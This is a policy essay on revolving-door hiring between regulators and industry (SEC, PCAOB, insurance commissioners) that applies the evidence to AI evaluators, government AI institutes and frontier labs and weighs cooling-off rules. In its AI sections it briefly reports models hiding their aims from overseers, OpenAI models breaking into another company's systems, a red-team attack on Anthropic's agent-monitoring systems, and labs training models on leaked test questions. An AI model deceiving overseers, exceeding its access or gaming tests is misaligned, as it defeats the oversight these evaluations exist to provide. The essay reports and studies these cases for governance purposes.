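deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested the two hypotheses on 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, 58% were still at the SEC, 31% had left for private law firms and 11% had gone elsewhere. The researchers could not use victories as a measure, because 93% of the cases ended in a settlement and a settlement can be harsh or mild. They looked instead at the damages the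 SEC obtained, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

Lawyers who later joined law firms differed little from the rest. They obtained more in the cases where the SEC won any damages, but were no more likely to bring in criminal prosecutors or charge the chief executive. The pattern was clearer when the researchers compared the firms the lawyers joined. Both hypotheses predict the largest effect on lawyers whose next employer has most use for SEC experience, so the researchers counted how often each law firm had defended a client in the sample. Lawyers who joined a firm that had done so twice had obtained 28% more in damages than those who joined a firm that had done so once. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. The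 last result is shaky, since chance alone would produce one at least that large about 6% of the time.

This supports the human capital hypothesis, but the lawyers may simply have been more able. The results held when deHaan and colleagues controlled for elite law school attendance, the number of cases each lawyer had worked on, and how likely the lawyer was to leave. They also argue that the distinction may not matter for policy, because the SEC gets tougher enforcement in either case, but it does matter for a waiting period. If the prospect of a job makes lawyers work harder, a long wait would reduce their effort while they are at the SEC. If able lawyers are merely more likely to get these jobs, the wait would not change current staff's effort, but it might deter able people from joining.

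The study also contains signs of leniency. Among SEC lawyers who later joined law firms that often faced the agency, those based in Washington, who had better access to senior officials, were less likely to have criminal proceedings in their cases. The SEC also won lower damages when the defending law firms employed more of its former lawyers. This resembles the alumni effect in auditing, but law firms that can attract SEC lawyers may also be better at defending clients. Neither pattern appeared in the other measures of enforcement.

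No lawyer in the sample joined a law firm that he or she had opposed in a case. The study therefore provides very little evidence about favours to a particular future employer, which are the main worry when an auditor joins a client. It also covers only cases in which the SEC filed charges, and the easiest favour would be not to file them. The researchers tried to test for this, very indirectly, by looking at cases that attracted heavy press coverage, where the SEC had little choice but to act. If lawyers normally did favours by dropping cases, they might have been more lenient in these, but they were not.

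A law firm is also an unusual future employer for a regulator because strict enforcement by the SEC gives it more clients to defend. An insurance company has no such reason to welcome a strict regulator. Tenekedjieva (2021), in *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation*, found that 38% of US state insurance commissioners went to work in the industry after their term. While in office, these commissioners were more lenient about whether insurers had enough capital. Insurers in their states overstated their capital by up to 10% during the 2008 financial crisis.

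The link does not prove that commissioners were bargaining for jobs, because those who are sympathetic to insurers may be both more lenient and more interested in working for one. Still, the contrast with the SEC lawyers makes sense, since officials have more reason to be strict if their next employer profits from expertise in the rules rather than from weak enforcement.

deHaan and colleagues also looked at lawyers who had come to the SEC from private law firms, and found no systematic difference between their cases and those of other lawyers. This doesn't contradict the study of SEC accountants. The accountants were more lenient when their own former firm had done the audit, whereas the test on lawyers did not single out cases against their former firms.

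### Inspectors who join audit firms

The PCAOB inspects a selection of each large firm's audits and reports the deficiencies it finds. Some of its inspectors later join those firms. POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington’s Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme* recounts an extreme case, in which KPMG hired PCAOB staff to learn which audits the board planned to inspect, and paid a $50 million fine.

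Hendricks, Landsman and Pena-Romera (2022), in *The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB*, asked whether hiring people from the PCAOB usually improves a firm's audits or merely helps it cheat. They found 104 people who had held inspection-related jobs at the PCAOB and moved to senior posts at the 11 largest audit firms, and compared these moves with the results of 2,361 inspections, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires*.

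Audit firms hired more former PCAOB employees after poor inspection results. A firm with about 16 deficiencies in an inspection hired roughly one more over the next 18 months than a firm with about nine. This is a large difference, since a typical firm hired only one in that time. Firms that hired from the PCAOB later had fewer deficiencies, but only from the year after the hire.

The delay matters because leaked inspection plans would help at once and then go out of date, while new methods and training take longer to have an effect. Hendricks and colleagues also studied people who moved to audit firms from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules. These recruits knew the rules well but had no inside knowledge of PCAOB inspections. Firms did not hire more of them after bad inspections, and their arrival was not associated with better results. The benefit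 therefore seems to come from something people learn at the PCAOB.

A simpler explanation is harder to dismiss: a firm with an unusually bad year will probably do better afterwards whoever it hires, partly because bad luck tends not to last and partly because the firm will also try other remedies. The comparison with hires from the standards board doesn't settle this, because firms did not hire them in response to bad results.

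Former inspectors could also teach a firm to satisfy inspectors without improving its audits. Even a large fall in deficiencies can be hard to interpret. In August 2026, the PCAOB published reports showing strikingly better inspection results at the Big Four. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) asks whether the firms have improved or the SEC's push for deregulation has made the PCAOB more lenient.

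Restatements are a better test because they don't depend on what an inspector chooses to report. Krishnan, Krishnan and Maex (2024), in *Does audit firm hiring of former PCAOB personnel improve audit quality?*, studied large audit firms as they began hiring former PCAOB staff in significant numbers in the early 2010s. Clients of the firms that hired them issued fewer restatements. Among clients that were more likely to misstate their accounts, abnormal accruals were also smaller, auditors' opinions on internal controls were more accurate, and audit fees were higher. The higher fees are more consistent with the firms doing more work on risky clients than with their only learning how to pass inspections.

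In George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?*, Maex explains that inspectors see the methods of many firms, while a partner who has spent a whole career at one firm may know only that firm's. This broader knowledge should stay useful longer than knowledge of the inspection plan, so here too a wait of about a year should remove more of the danger than of the benefit. Instead of a waiting period, Maex prefers temporary moves under fixed conditions, as in an SEC fellowship programme for accountants.

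Neither study shows how strict the inspectors were before they left. The hiring pattern does give inspectors as a group a reason to be strict, because firms wanted more of them after inspections that found many problems. The incentive is weaker for an individual inspector, because writing up one more deficiency raises demand for all inspectors only slightly and may annoy the partner who could offer that inspector a job.

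### What happens when officials have to wait

A change in the rules is a better test of what a waiting period does than a comparison of officials who leave with those who stay, since the two groups may differ in other ways. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) studies the one-year ban in American federal ethics law on senior officials' contacts with their former agency. Officials under the ban can still take any job in industry. A senior SEC lawyer can go straight to a law firm and advise its clients behind the scenes, but for a year cannot write to SEC staff on the clients' behalf or sit in on the clients' meetings with the staff.

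Under the rules the researchers studied, the ban applies to senior officials, and basic pay determines who counts as senior. In 2021 the threshold was $172,400, so an official earning less than that could avoid the ban by turning down a raise to $175,000. If officials care about their prospects in industry, unusually many of them should earn slightly less than the threshold. The researchers used about 22 million annual pay records from 2004 to 2021 to estimate how many people would have earned each amount without the ban, allowing for the tendency of staff to cluster at the top of their pay grades.

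The researchers found such a cluster at 33 of the 166 agencies they tested. At these agencies, about half of the people who would otherwise have earned a little over the threshold kept their pay under it, and some gave up as much as $6,400 a year. When the researchers repeated the test with a false threshold $20,000 lower, only two agencies showed a cluster. So many officials accepted lower pay to avoid a modest one-year restriction on contact.

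The SEC's staff were exempt from the ban until April 2014, and the cluster appeared there only after the exemption ended. The researchers then compared enforcement lawyers within $5,000 of the threshold on either side, from 2010 to 2017. Before the exemption ended, the two groups brought similar numbers of cases. Afterwards, those above the threshold brought more cases than those below it, and were more likely to lead a case, allege fraud, ask a court to freeze assets and file cases that the defendant contested. Kalmenovitz and colleagues conclude that lawyers became less lenient once they had less to gain from leaving.

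However, the ban also changed who was in each group. The share of these lawyers below the threshold rose from 64% to 94%, presumably because those who wanted to leave kept their pay down. The few who remained above it may already have been the most committed to enforcement. The percentages imply that only about 60 of the sample's 1,502 yearly records are for lawyers above the threshold after the change. The study is good evidence that officials respond to a waiting period, but weaker evidence that it made any particular lawyer stricter.

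It seems to conflict with the study by deHaan and colleagues, in which lawyers who later joined firms that specialized in SEC work were tougher. Both could be right, because one study mainly measured how many cases lawyers brought and the other measured how severe the outcomes were in cases the SEC brought. A lawyer who wants to impress future employers might choose fewer cases and pursue them harder.

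Kalmenovitz and colleagues also used a model to estimate how other rules would affect leniency and recruitment at the agencies where staff avoided the ban.

| Change to the one-year ban | Leniency | Supply of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Extend it to two years | 0.5% lower | 0.13% lower |
| Abolish it | 1.7% higher | 0.2% higher |

On these figures, an agency that could recruit 10,000 people would lose about 13 if the ban doubled to two years. This suggests that fears about recruitment are exaggerated, at least for a rule that lets people take the job they want. But the estimate depends on an assumption about how strongly people respond to lifetime pay, and the researchers did not observe anyone declining to join. The model also counts people without measuring how good they are. The effects on leniency are small partly because staff can avoid a longer ban in the same way as a shorter one.

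Evidence from actual changes in recruitment is scarce. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Law and Long of the state commissioners who regulate electricity companies. After states restricted their later employment, commissioners served shorter terms and had trouble finding private jobs. Electricity prices for industry fell for a while, but prices for homes and shops did not change. This may mean that the restrictions attracted weaker candidates, though such rules make it hard for even able people to find jobs in industry. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Strickland, which found that longer waiting periods before state lawmakers could lobby did not significantly reduce the number who became lobbyists.

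Congress tightened its own one-year ban in 2007, after a lobbying scandal. The ban limits contact between former staff and their old colleagues, but it covers only those who earned at least 75% of a member's salary, or $130,500 from 2009. Cain and Drutman found in 2014 that fewer of the staff it covered became lobbyists afterwards, while demand rose for staff it didn't cover. Wirsching, in *Sorting for K Street*, used records of all full-time congressional staff from 2001 to 2016 to show that staff had begun to keep their salaries just below the threshold, so the ban may have worked less well than it seemed. One asked their boss not to give them a pay rise because "I don't want to get this extra lobbying ban".

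Moving below the threshold raised a person's chance of becoming a lobbyist straight after leaving Congress by about two percentage points. The average chance was 1.5% a year. Lobbyists who had moved below the threshold also brought in more money in their first year than former colleagues whom the ban covered. The tighter rule may therefore have changed who became a lobbyist more than how many people did.

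People can avoid a waiting period if it depends on something they control. Auditors may find it harder to avoid one by changing their pay, because the SEC's rule for auditors depends on their role in the audit. But the rule's ten-hour threshold relies on time records that audit firms keep themselves, and the Conviviality case showed that a partner can manipulate those records.

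## Who moves between AI evaluators, government institutes and labs, and what rules bind them

Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop the most capable AI models. They test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and let some outsiders test them too. These outsiders do roughly what financial auditors do, though with less power, and many used to work for the labs.

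The best-known private evaluators are METR, which studies how much models can do without human help, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that hide their real aims from the people running them. The British government tests models at its AI Security Institute. The American equivalent, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is a small division of the Commerce Department with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

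The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, says labs may want outside evaluators to check the lab's own tests, run tests the evaluators design themselves, or help design the lab's internal tests. An audit firm could not both help design and check a listed client's tests in this way, because the international ethics code forbids services whose results the firm might later have to audit. An evaluator who helps a lab design a test may find it hard to criticize that test later, even without changing employer.

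In many cases, labs can also refuse to be tested, whereas a listed company must be audited. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute in September 2026. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht complains that when labs do invite evaluators to investigate an incident, the evaluators get six days and must then explain everything they were not allowed to do.

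### From labs to evaluators and institutes

Several people who built these organizations came from labs. Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano started after leaving OpenAI in 2021. Christiano became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, did safety research at OpenAI and then at Google DeepMind.

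Jade Leung worked on AI governance at OpenAI before becoming chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. She left that post at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She didn't go back to a lab, but also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

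Christiano left OpenAI about three years before joining the US institute, a gap longer than any of the main waiting periods for auditors. Irving came to the British institute from Google DeepMind, whose models the institute tests. If AI testers resemble the SEC accountants whom Kubic and colleagues studied, the risk of leniency is greatest when someone assesses a former employer in the first few years, and much smaller when the same person assesses a rival lab. There appears to be no published evidence that any of these people were lenient toward a former employer.

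Evaluators would be hard to staff without former lab employees. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue for stronger outside checks but accept that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the labs. They hope independent verification will become its own field, with engineers and security researchers who build their careers outside the labs. Until then, a strict ban on hiring from labs would leave evaluators with fewer people who know how labs train and test their models.

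### From evaluators and institutes to labs

The clearest case in the other direction is Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute. She left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic, one of the labs that had agreed to let the institute test its models. There she led work on socially beneficial uses of AI. The SEC's rule doesn't require auditors to wait before joining a client in a job with no influence over the accounts, and a similar rule for AI might not have covered her move.

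Two of Apollo's co-founders left for Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models and wants to use what it learns to design them. At least one other Apollo employee went to Google DeepMind. Goodfire is not one of the big labs whose models Apollo tests, so a rule modelled on the auditors' waiting periods would probably restrict only the move to Google DeepMind, and only if the person had tested that lab's models.

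Nobody appears to have published a count of moves among evaluators, institutes and labs. POGO's review of PCAOB staff on LinkedIn would be easy to repeat for evaluators, since they are small and many of their staff have public profiles. The most useful figure would be the number of people who joined a lab within a year or two of testing its models. The well-known cases show that leaders move in both directions, but provide little information about the researchers who run the tests. They are also weak evidence of harm, for the same reason as a list of accounting scandals involving former auditors.

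### Turnover at the US institute

The US institute lost two directors between April and July 2026. The government hired one in April and fired him within days. 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026) identifies him as Collin Burns, a former OpenAI researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and gave no reason. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman, the director of the institute's parent agency, then became the institute's acting head as well.

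The White House has taken a larger part in running the institute. In October the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The institute has also stopped publishing its research. Some critics fear that the government could tone down the institute's findings to please the technology industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money.

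A cooling-off period would not protect testers from pressure by their own superiors. It can also be a poor fit for an agency whose directors leave so quickly. A director who came straight from a lab and had to avoid its affairs for a year, but left after three months, would never get to work on them.

### Rules for government testers

Staff at the government institutes are subject to general ethics rules that long predate frontier model testing. Most restrict what people can do in a new job or require them to get permission to take it, and few ban the job outright.

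| Rule | What it restricts | How long | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: 18 U.S.C. 207 | Representing a company to the government on a specific matter the official worked on | Permanently | Justice Department |
| US: 18 U.S.C. 207, senior officials | Contacting their old department on someone else's behalf to influence it | One year | Justice Department |
| US: 18 U.S.C. 208 | Working on matters that affect a company in which the official owns shares or with which the official is discussing a job | While the interest lasts | Justice Department |
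| US: federal impartiality rule | Working on specific matters that involve a recent employer, without permission | One year after leaving that employer | The official's agency |
| UK: business appointment rules | Taking certain outside jobs without approval, which may come with a wait or a ban on lobbying | Up to two years for the most senior officials, usually one for others | Civil Service Commission for the most senior; departments for others |
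| EU: Article 16 of the Staff Regulations | Taking a job without telling the institution, which can forbid it or set conditions | Two years | The institution, which for the AI Office is the European Commission |

Under American law, a scientist who tests Anthropic's models for a government institute on Friday can start work at Anthropic on Monday. If she worked on the agreement that gave the institute access to those models, section 207 would probably bar her from ever representing Anthropic to the government about that agreement. But she could still tell her new colleagues how the institute designs its tests. Section 207 therefore does more to prevent officials from deferring to a former colleague who argues a lab's case than to prevent labs from gaining inside knowledge.

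Like the audit rules on job talks, Section 208 requires an official who is negotiating a job with a lab to stop working on matters that affect it. The penalties are much harsher, because a breach is a crime. The section also applies to people who arrive from a lab with shares in it. The rules exempt small holdings only in publicly traded companies, so a recruit with shares in a private lab would generally have to sell them, get a waiver or stay out of matters that affect the lab.

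The federal impartiality rule also covers people who come from industry, including those who join the SEC. It could explain why the accountants in Kubic and colleagues' study rarely reviewed a former employer's clients in their first year. If AI testers are similarly biased, one year is probably too short for them as well.

In Britain, the restrictions depend heavily on what the approving body decides in each case. It may require a senior official to wait before starting a job or to agree not to lobby the government, while many junior staff need no approval unless the job raises a particular conflict. In October 2025 the government closed the committee that advised on the most senior moves, a body critics had long called toothless. The Civil Service Commission took over the cases of senior officials, and the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards those of former ministers.

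Shortly before it closed, the committee let Rishi Sunak, whose government had set up the British institute, start advising Microsoft and Anthropic at once. It told him not to lobby the government for them until two years after he had left office. Like the American rule, this restricted contact with former colleagues rather than the job itself.

On paper, the EU has the strongest power to restrict these moves. Its AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, is part of the European Commission. The Commission can forbid departing staff from taking a job that relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the Commission's interests. Senior officials also may not, in principle, lobby their former colleagues for a year after leaving. The rules apply with some adjustments to temporary and contract staff. How much they deter staff from joining labs depends on how often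 the Commission forbids such moves.

### A chairman with two jobs

In September 2026, British officials dealt with a conflict between a public post and a job at an AI lab. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science. He joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America and at first intended to remain ARIA's chair, according to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026). ARIA does not test models for the government, but an institute that does could easily face the same conflict.

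Officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards with him in August, according to a letter to Parliament from the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026). Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and ARIA would make sure he couldn't use its information to help the company. The public learned of the job on 2 September.

Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called the arrangement a clear conflict of interest. In her letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether any conflict was too serious to manage through recusal (staying out of the decisions concerned). Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, saying he didn't want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from MPs had forced him out.

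McDonald let Clifford stay as chair until 6 November under stricter conditions. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time, and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. Clifford also had to consider whether Anthropic's public positions might conflict with his duties. McDonald expressed confidence in these arrangements and ordered a review of how the department handles conflicts of interest, but did not say what sort of conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve.

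Recusal works best when the conflict affects a small part of someone's work. Onwurah pointed out that much of the research ARIA funds involves AI, so its chair might have had to miss many important discussions. A tester could have the same problem, because there are only a handful of frontier labs and recusal from one could rule out a large share of the institute's work.

### Private evaluators

The government rules don't cover METR, Apollo or other private evaluators, which have to set their own. An evaluator could require staff to report job discussions with a lab, sell shares in labs or stay out of tests of a former employer's models. Published policies on these points are hard to find, and no evaluator appears to have published a waiting period for people who leave to join a lab. Some may have private rules in employment contracts, but these can't reassure outsiders who haven't seen them.

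The labs have not filled this gap. The Frontier Model Forum wants outside assessors to be rigorous, expert and independent in their judgement, and to protect confidential information, but it sets no rule on where their staff have worked before or may work next. Labs have one reason of their own to want such a rule, since an evaluator who has seen an unreleased model could join a competitor. Confidentiality agreements address that risk but don't stop an evaluator from favouring a future employer.

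### What AI laws say about evaluators' staff

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code calls for independent outside evaluations of models that could pose systemic risks, though a company can go without them if, for example, it searches properly and finds no suitable evaluator. The code covers evaluators' expertise, testing skills and information security, but sets no waiting period for their staff. The AI Act is more explicit about the scientific panel that advises the AI Office, whose members must be independent of any AI provider.

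California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large labs to publish a safety framework that covers how they use outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act is broadly similar. Both laws mainly govern what labs must disclose, and neither imposes a cooling-off period on people who test models. California has since adopted a system of independent verification organizations, according to Leicht.

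The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, goes into more detail about who may check a lab. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it, and its other sponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The bill would require yearly audits of labs that, over three years, have more than $50 million in revenue and spend at least $1 billion on developing AI. The auditor would check whether the lab had followed its own safety framework. The auditor and the lab could not have a financial interest in each other, and the lab could not make payment depend on the result. The report would name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, so readers could at least see whether the lead auditor had recently left the lab.

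A lab with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organization to judge whether the framework was good enough to control catastrophic risks, and to report at least every six months. The organization would need a licence from a new under secretary of commerce, who could grant one only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry. It would have to audit its own staff and leaders for independence, and the person in charge of each assessment would certify that the organization had no conflicts of interest. Subcontractors would have to meet the same conflict rules.

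None of these provisions includes a waiting period, but the bill gives the under secretary 180 days to write rules defining a conflict of interest, and those rules could add one. Much would depend on what "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" means. A strict reading could exclude anyone who had recently worked at any lab, while a loose one might require only that staff own no shares in one. Verifiers would also find a strict reading hard to meet, because the bill requires them to describe their staff's technical qualifications, and labs employ most people with such qualifications. Congress's audit office would report every year on how independent the verifiers were.

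The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries that resulted from wilful misconduct. Audit firms have no such protection, and the risk of being sued is one reason for them to stand up to a former colleague. A verifier could still lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe, but it would have to rely more than an audit firm does on conflict rules to stay independent.

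### Is the overlap a problem?

An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has argued that evaluators are not independent of the labs. This is partly because labs decide whether and when evaluators can test a model and what they may say about it. The adviser reports hearing from insiders that they could lose access if they criticized a lab in public. The adviser also lists many of the moves described above, and says that having a few senior people from industry can be good but that the overall pattern looks bad.

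A defender of the evaluators replied that the SEC and the US Treasury also recruit from the industry they oversee, because few other people understand it, and that critics should look at what evaluators have done, not whom they used to work with. The critic answered that organizations can hide their conduct and that people's ties are harder to fake, so the ties are worth considering even if they prove nothing alone. They also argued about an official at the US institute who had once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive. Another participant objected that this was nine years earlier and was not evidence about the official's work.

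The study of SEC accountants partly supports both sides. It gives outsiders good reason to treat a tester's recent job at the lab being tested as a warning sign, but it also suggests that an institute could reduce the risk and keep its experts by changing who tests which lab. An old friendship or a job at a different lab is a much weaker warning sign, because the study did not test such ties.

The argument about access is harder to answer. Even an evaluator whose staff had never worked at a lab would have reason to be careful if the lab could shut it out. Access creates pressure in the same way as the fees Arthur Andersen earned from Waste Management, and a waiting period would not remove that pressure. The critic's side also has an interest in the outcome, because the critic wants donors to support campaigns for regulation instead of evaluations and suggests ControlAI as one option.

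Leicht thinks familiarity with the labs is both useful and risky. In Leicht's proposal, evaluators would work inside the labs, reading internal messages and talking to staff, who would be less open with government officials they didn't know. Making evaluation compulsory would let evaluators be tougher, because labs could no longer choose whether to admit them. Leicht concedes that evaluators might still come to share the labs' views, and suggests rotating them. Rotation would be difficult at present because, by Leicht's account, METR is closest to being able to do the whole job, Apollo is making progress towards it, and the others are still far from it.

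## What a cooling-off rule for AI evaluation would have to settle

Several proposals for independent AI evaluation discuss conflicts of interest among evaluators' staff, but none specifies how long people should wait before moving between an evaluator and a lab. California's lawmakers considered a twelve-month wait in both directions, then kept it only for people moving from a lab to an evaluator.

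### The proposals and a first law

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make the most detailed proposal. Several of them work at METR or Apollo, which such rules would bind. They want "cooling-off periods when moving, in both directions, between industry and audit roles", but don't say how long these should be. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, they would let recent lab employees do narrow technical work as subcontractors while someone else leads the audit. The lead auditor could then lead in name only while a subcontractor does the real work. They say this could happen under any conflict-of-interest rules, and suggest making lead auditors sign their findings.

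*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists several threats to evaluators' independence, including evaluators later taking jobs at companies they assessed. Its main proposals are that labs pay into a common fund that chooses and pays the evaluators, that evaluators rotate between labs, and that a second person check important work. It does not propose a waiting period before evaluators can join a company they assessed.

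Neither does *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 comparison of nine auditing regimes by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues. It defines independence as the "absence of conflicts of interest", and its example of a conflict is an auditor whom the audited company selects or pays. Such an auditor may be lenient in order to be selected again, so the paper calls for public bodies to take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests.

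In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) mention contractual cooling-off periods mainly as a way to protect labs' secrets. They worry that such periods limit evaluators' careers and make recruiting harder, so they put more weight on disclosing and managing conflicts of interest.

California's AB 1405, signed on 9 September 2026, goes further than these proposals by setting a specific time limit. From 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with the state's laws must register. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not assign someone to audit a company if that person worked there on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. People conducting an audit may not seek or accept a job with the audited company during the audit, but they can do so the day after they finish.

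An earlier draft, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), would also have stopped an auditor from accepting a job with the audited company within 12 months of the audit, but lawmakers dropped that ban. The state agency that runs the register may adopt further independence standards, so it could try to restore it. The law probably doesn't cover the voluntary tests that METR and Apollo run before a model's release, because it applies only to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

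### Who would wait, and for which jobs

The SEC's ten-hour threshold would exempt few people in embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's. According to Charnock and colleagues, in the first, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. That summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into another company's systems.

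Hours may also be a poor measure of influence. The evaluators at OpenAI had so much material that they left a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents. Someone who decides in two hours what the agents should look for could affect the findings more than a colleague who spends a week checking their output.

A rule based on access to confidential information would cover that person, as well as people who never tested the lab's models but know the evaluator's secret test questions, which a lab could use to train a model to pass. But in a small organization the rule may cover almost everybody, including staff with no say in the findings, because almost everybody may have seen something confidential.

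It seems better to cover anyone who led an assessment or substantially influenced its findings, and to deal with secret tests separately. An evaluator can replace the tests a departing employee knows, just as an audit team can change its plan. If replacing the tests would take many months, a cooling-off period for the few people who know the answers makes sense.

The SEC restricts jobs that can influence the accounts or the people who prepare them. The equivalent jobs at a lab would be those that can influence what evaluators see or how the lab responds to them. These would include the head of safety testing and the staff who prepare evidence for evaluators. California's test for people who come from a lab is whether they had "material responsibility for, or material participation in, the subject matter of the audit". A rule for people going to a lab could use the same words.

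If the rule covers only a narrow list of jobs, a lab could still reward a lenient evaluator with a well-paid post unrelated to safety. Covering every job would prevent this but also stop people from taking harmless ones. In either case, the rule should apply only to labs the person has assessed. The Moody's analysts in Kempf's study did better work when they had good prospects outside, and a ban on joining any lab would remove most of the outside jobs open to evaluators.

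### A lab that releases a model every two months

Under the SEC's rule, an auditor must sit out one completed audit before joining the client. Suppose a lab releases a model every two months, starting on 1 January 2027, and an evaluator tests each one before its release. If we count as the SEC does, the test of the March model runs from 2 January to 1 March, and the test of the May model from 2 March to 1 May.

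Someone who last worked on the March model could join the lab on 2 May 2027, once the evaluator had completed the May test without them. The wait would be 62 days for someone who stopped on 1 March and 120 days for someone who stopped on 2 January. Under a fixed one-year wait, the person who stopped on 1 March could not join until 1 March 2028, after the evaluator had tested six more models.

A two-month wait would hardly deter anyone from favouring a future employer. If the lab pays $500,000 a year more than the evaluator does, the wait costs the person about $83,000, and the lab would probably hold the job open, since many recruits have to give notice anyway. A full year costs $500,000, and the lab might fill the post in the meantime.

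Two months would also do little about deference, because the evaluator's team would have barely changed. A year gives the team more time to change, but Kubic and colleagues found that SEC accountants' bias towards their old firms was strongest in the first three to five years. At a small evaluator, everyone may have worked with the person who left.

Neither rule reliably protects secret tests. If the evaluator uses the same questions for the May and July models, its former employee who joined the lab in May already knows the questions for July. A fixed year helps only if the evaluator replaces the questions before the year ends.

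The SEC's test works for accounts because companies publish them once a year. Legislators may eventually put AI audits on a similar schedule. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois will require large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028, and that the FRONTIER bill in Congress would require assessments every six months. The table shows how long someone would have to wait under the SEC's test on each schedule.

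| How often the evaluator assesses the lab | Wait until it completes one assessment without the person |
|---|---|
| Every two months | Two to four months |
| Every six months, as in the FRONTIER bill | Six months to a year |
| Every year, as in Illinois from 2028 | One to two years |
| Continuously | Unclear, because no assessment ends |
| Never again | No end |

The last two rows describe real possibilities. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with a public report at least every quarter. If each report counted as an audit, the wait would be three to six months. A lab that can refuse to be tested could also stop working with an evaluator, and the evaluator's former staff would then wait indefinitely for the next assessment.

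A lab could also shorten the wait by releasing a minor update and having the evaluator test it. The international accounting code prevents a similar tactic by requiring that the accounts cover at least twelve months. An AI rule could require a full year and one complete assessment without the person. It could drop the second condition if no assessment takes place within, say, two years.

### When the clock starts

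If the cooling-off year started when the person last worked on assessing the lab, as under the American and EU audit rules, someone who has been testing Anthropic's models could spend it testing Google DeepMind's. This would keep scarce experts at work and place little burden on them.

However, the separation may be small in practice. A large audit firm can move a manager to a client in another office, but at an AI evaluator, the people who test different labs may share a room, a set of tests and a boss. A stricter rule would start the cooling-off period when the person last had access to the lab's confidential information or to the tests planned for it. At a small evaluator, that could be the day they leave, and they would then have to find other work for a year. That burden is probably justified only for the people who lead assessments.

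The rule would also have to define when someone takes a job. The sensible choice is the day they sign the contract, as in Case C-950/19, because otherwise a lab could hire an evaluator in the middle of an assessment.

### Who bears the penalty

The American audit rule disqualifies the audit firm, and it works because the client needs an auditor. In AI, such a rule could backfire, because a lab that found an evaluator too strict could disqualify the whole organization by hiring one of its staff. The lab would lose nothing if the law didn't require testing, and if testing were required, the lab could turn to a more lenient evaluator.

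A penalty on the individual avoids this problem but is hard to make effective. Evaluators have no professional licence to lose, and a lab could easily reimburse them for a fine. Removal from California's register would hurt an auditing organization much more than someone who has already left it for a lab.

It may be best to penalize the lab, since it gains from the hire and can ask candidates what they have worked on. A rule could require a lab that hired too early to announce the hire and pay a second evaluator to redo or review the assessments its recruit had worked on, while the first evaluator kept its access. None of the main audit rules penalizes the client in this way, so there is no record of how well it works.

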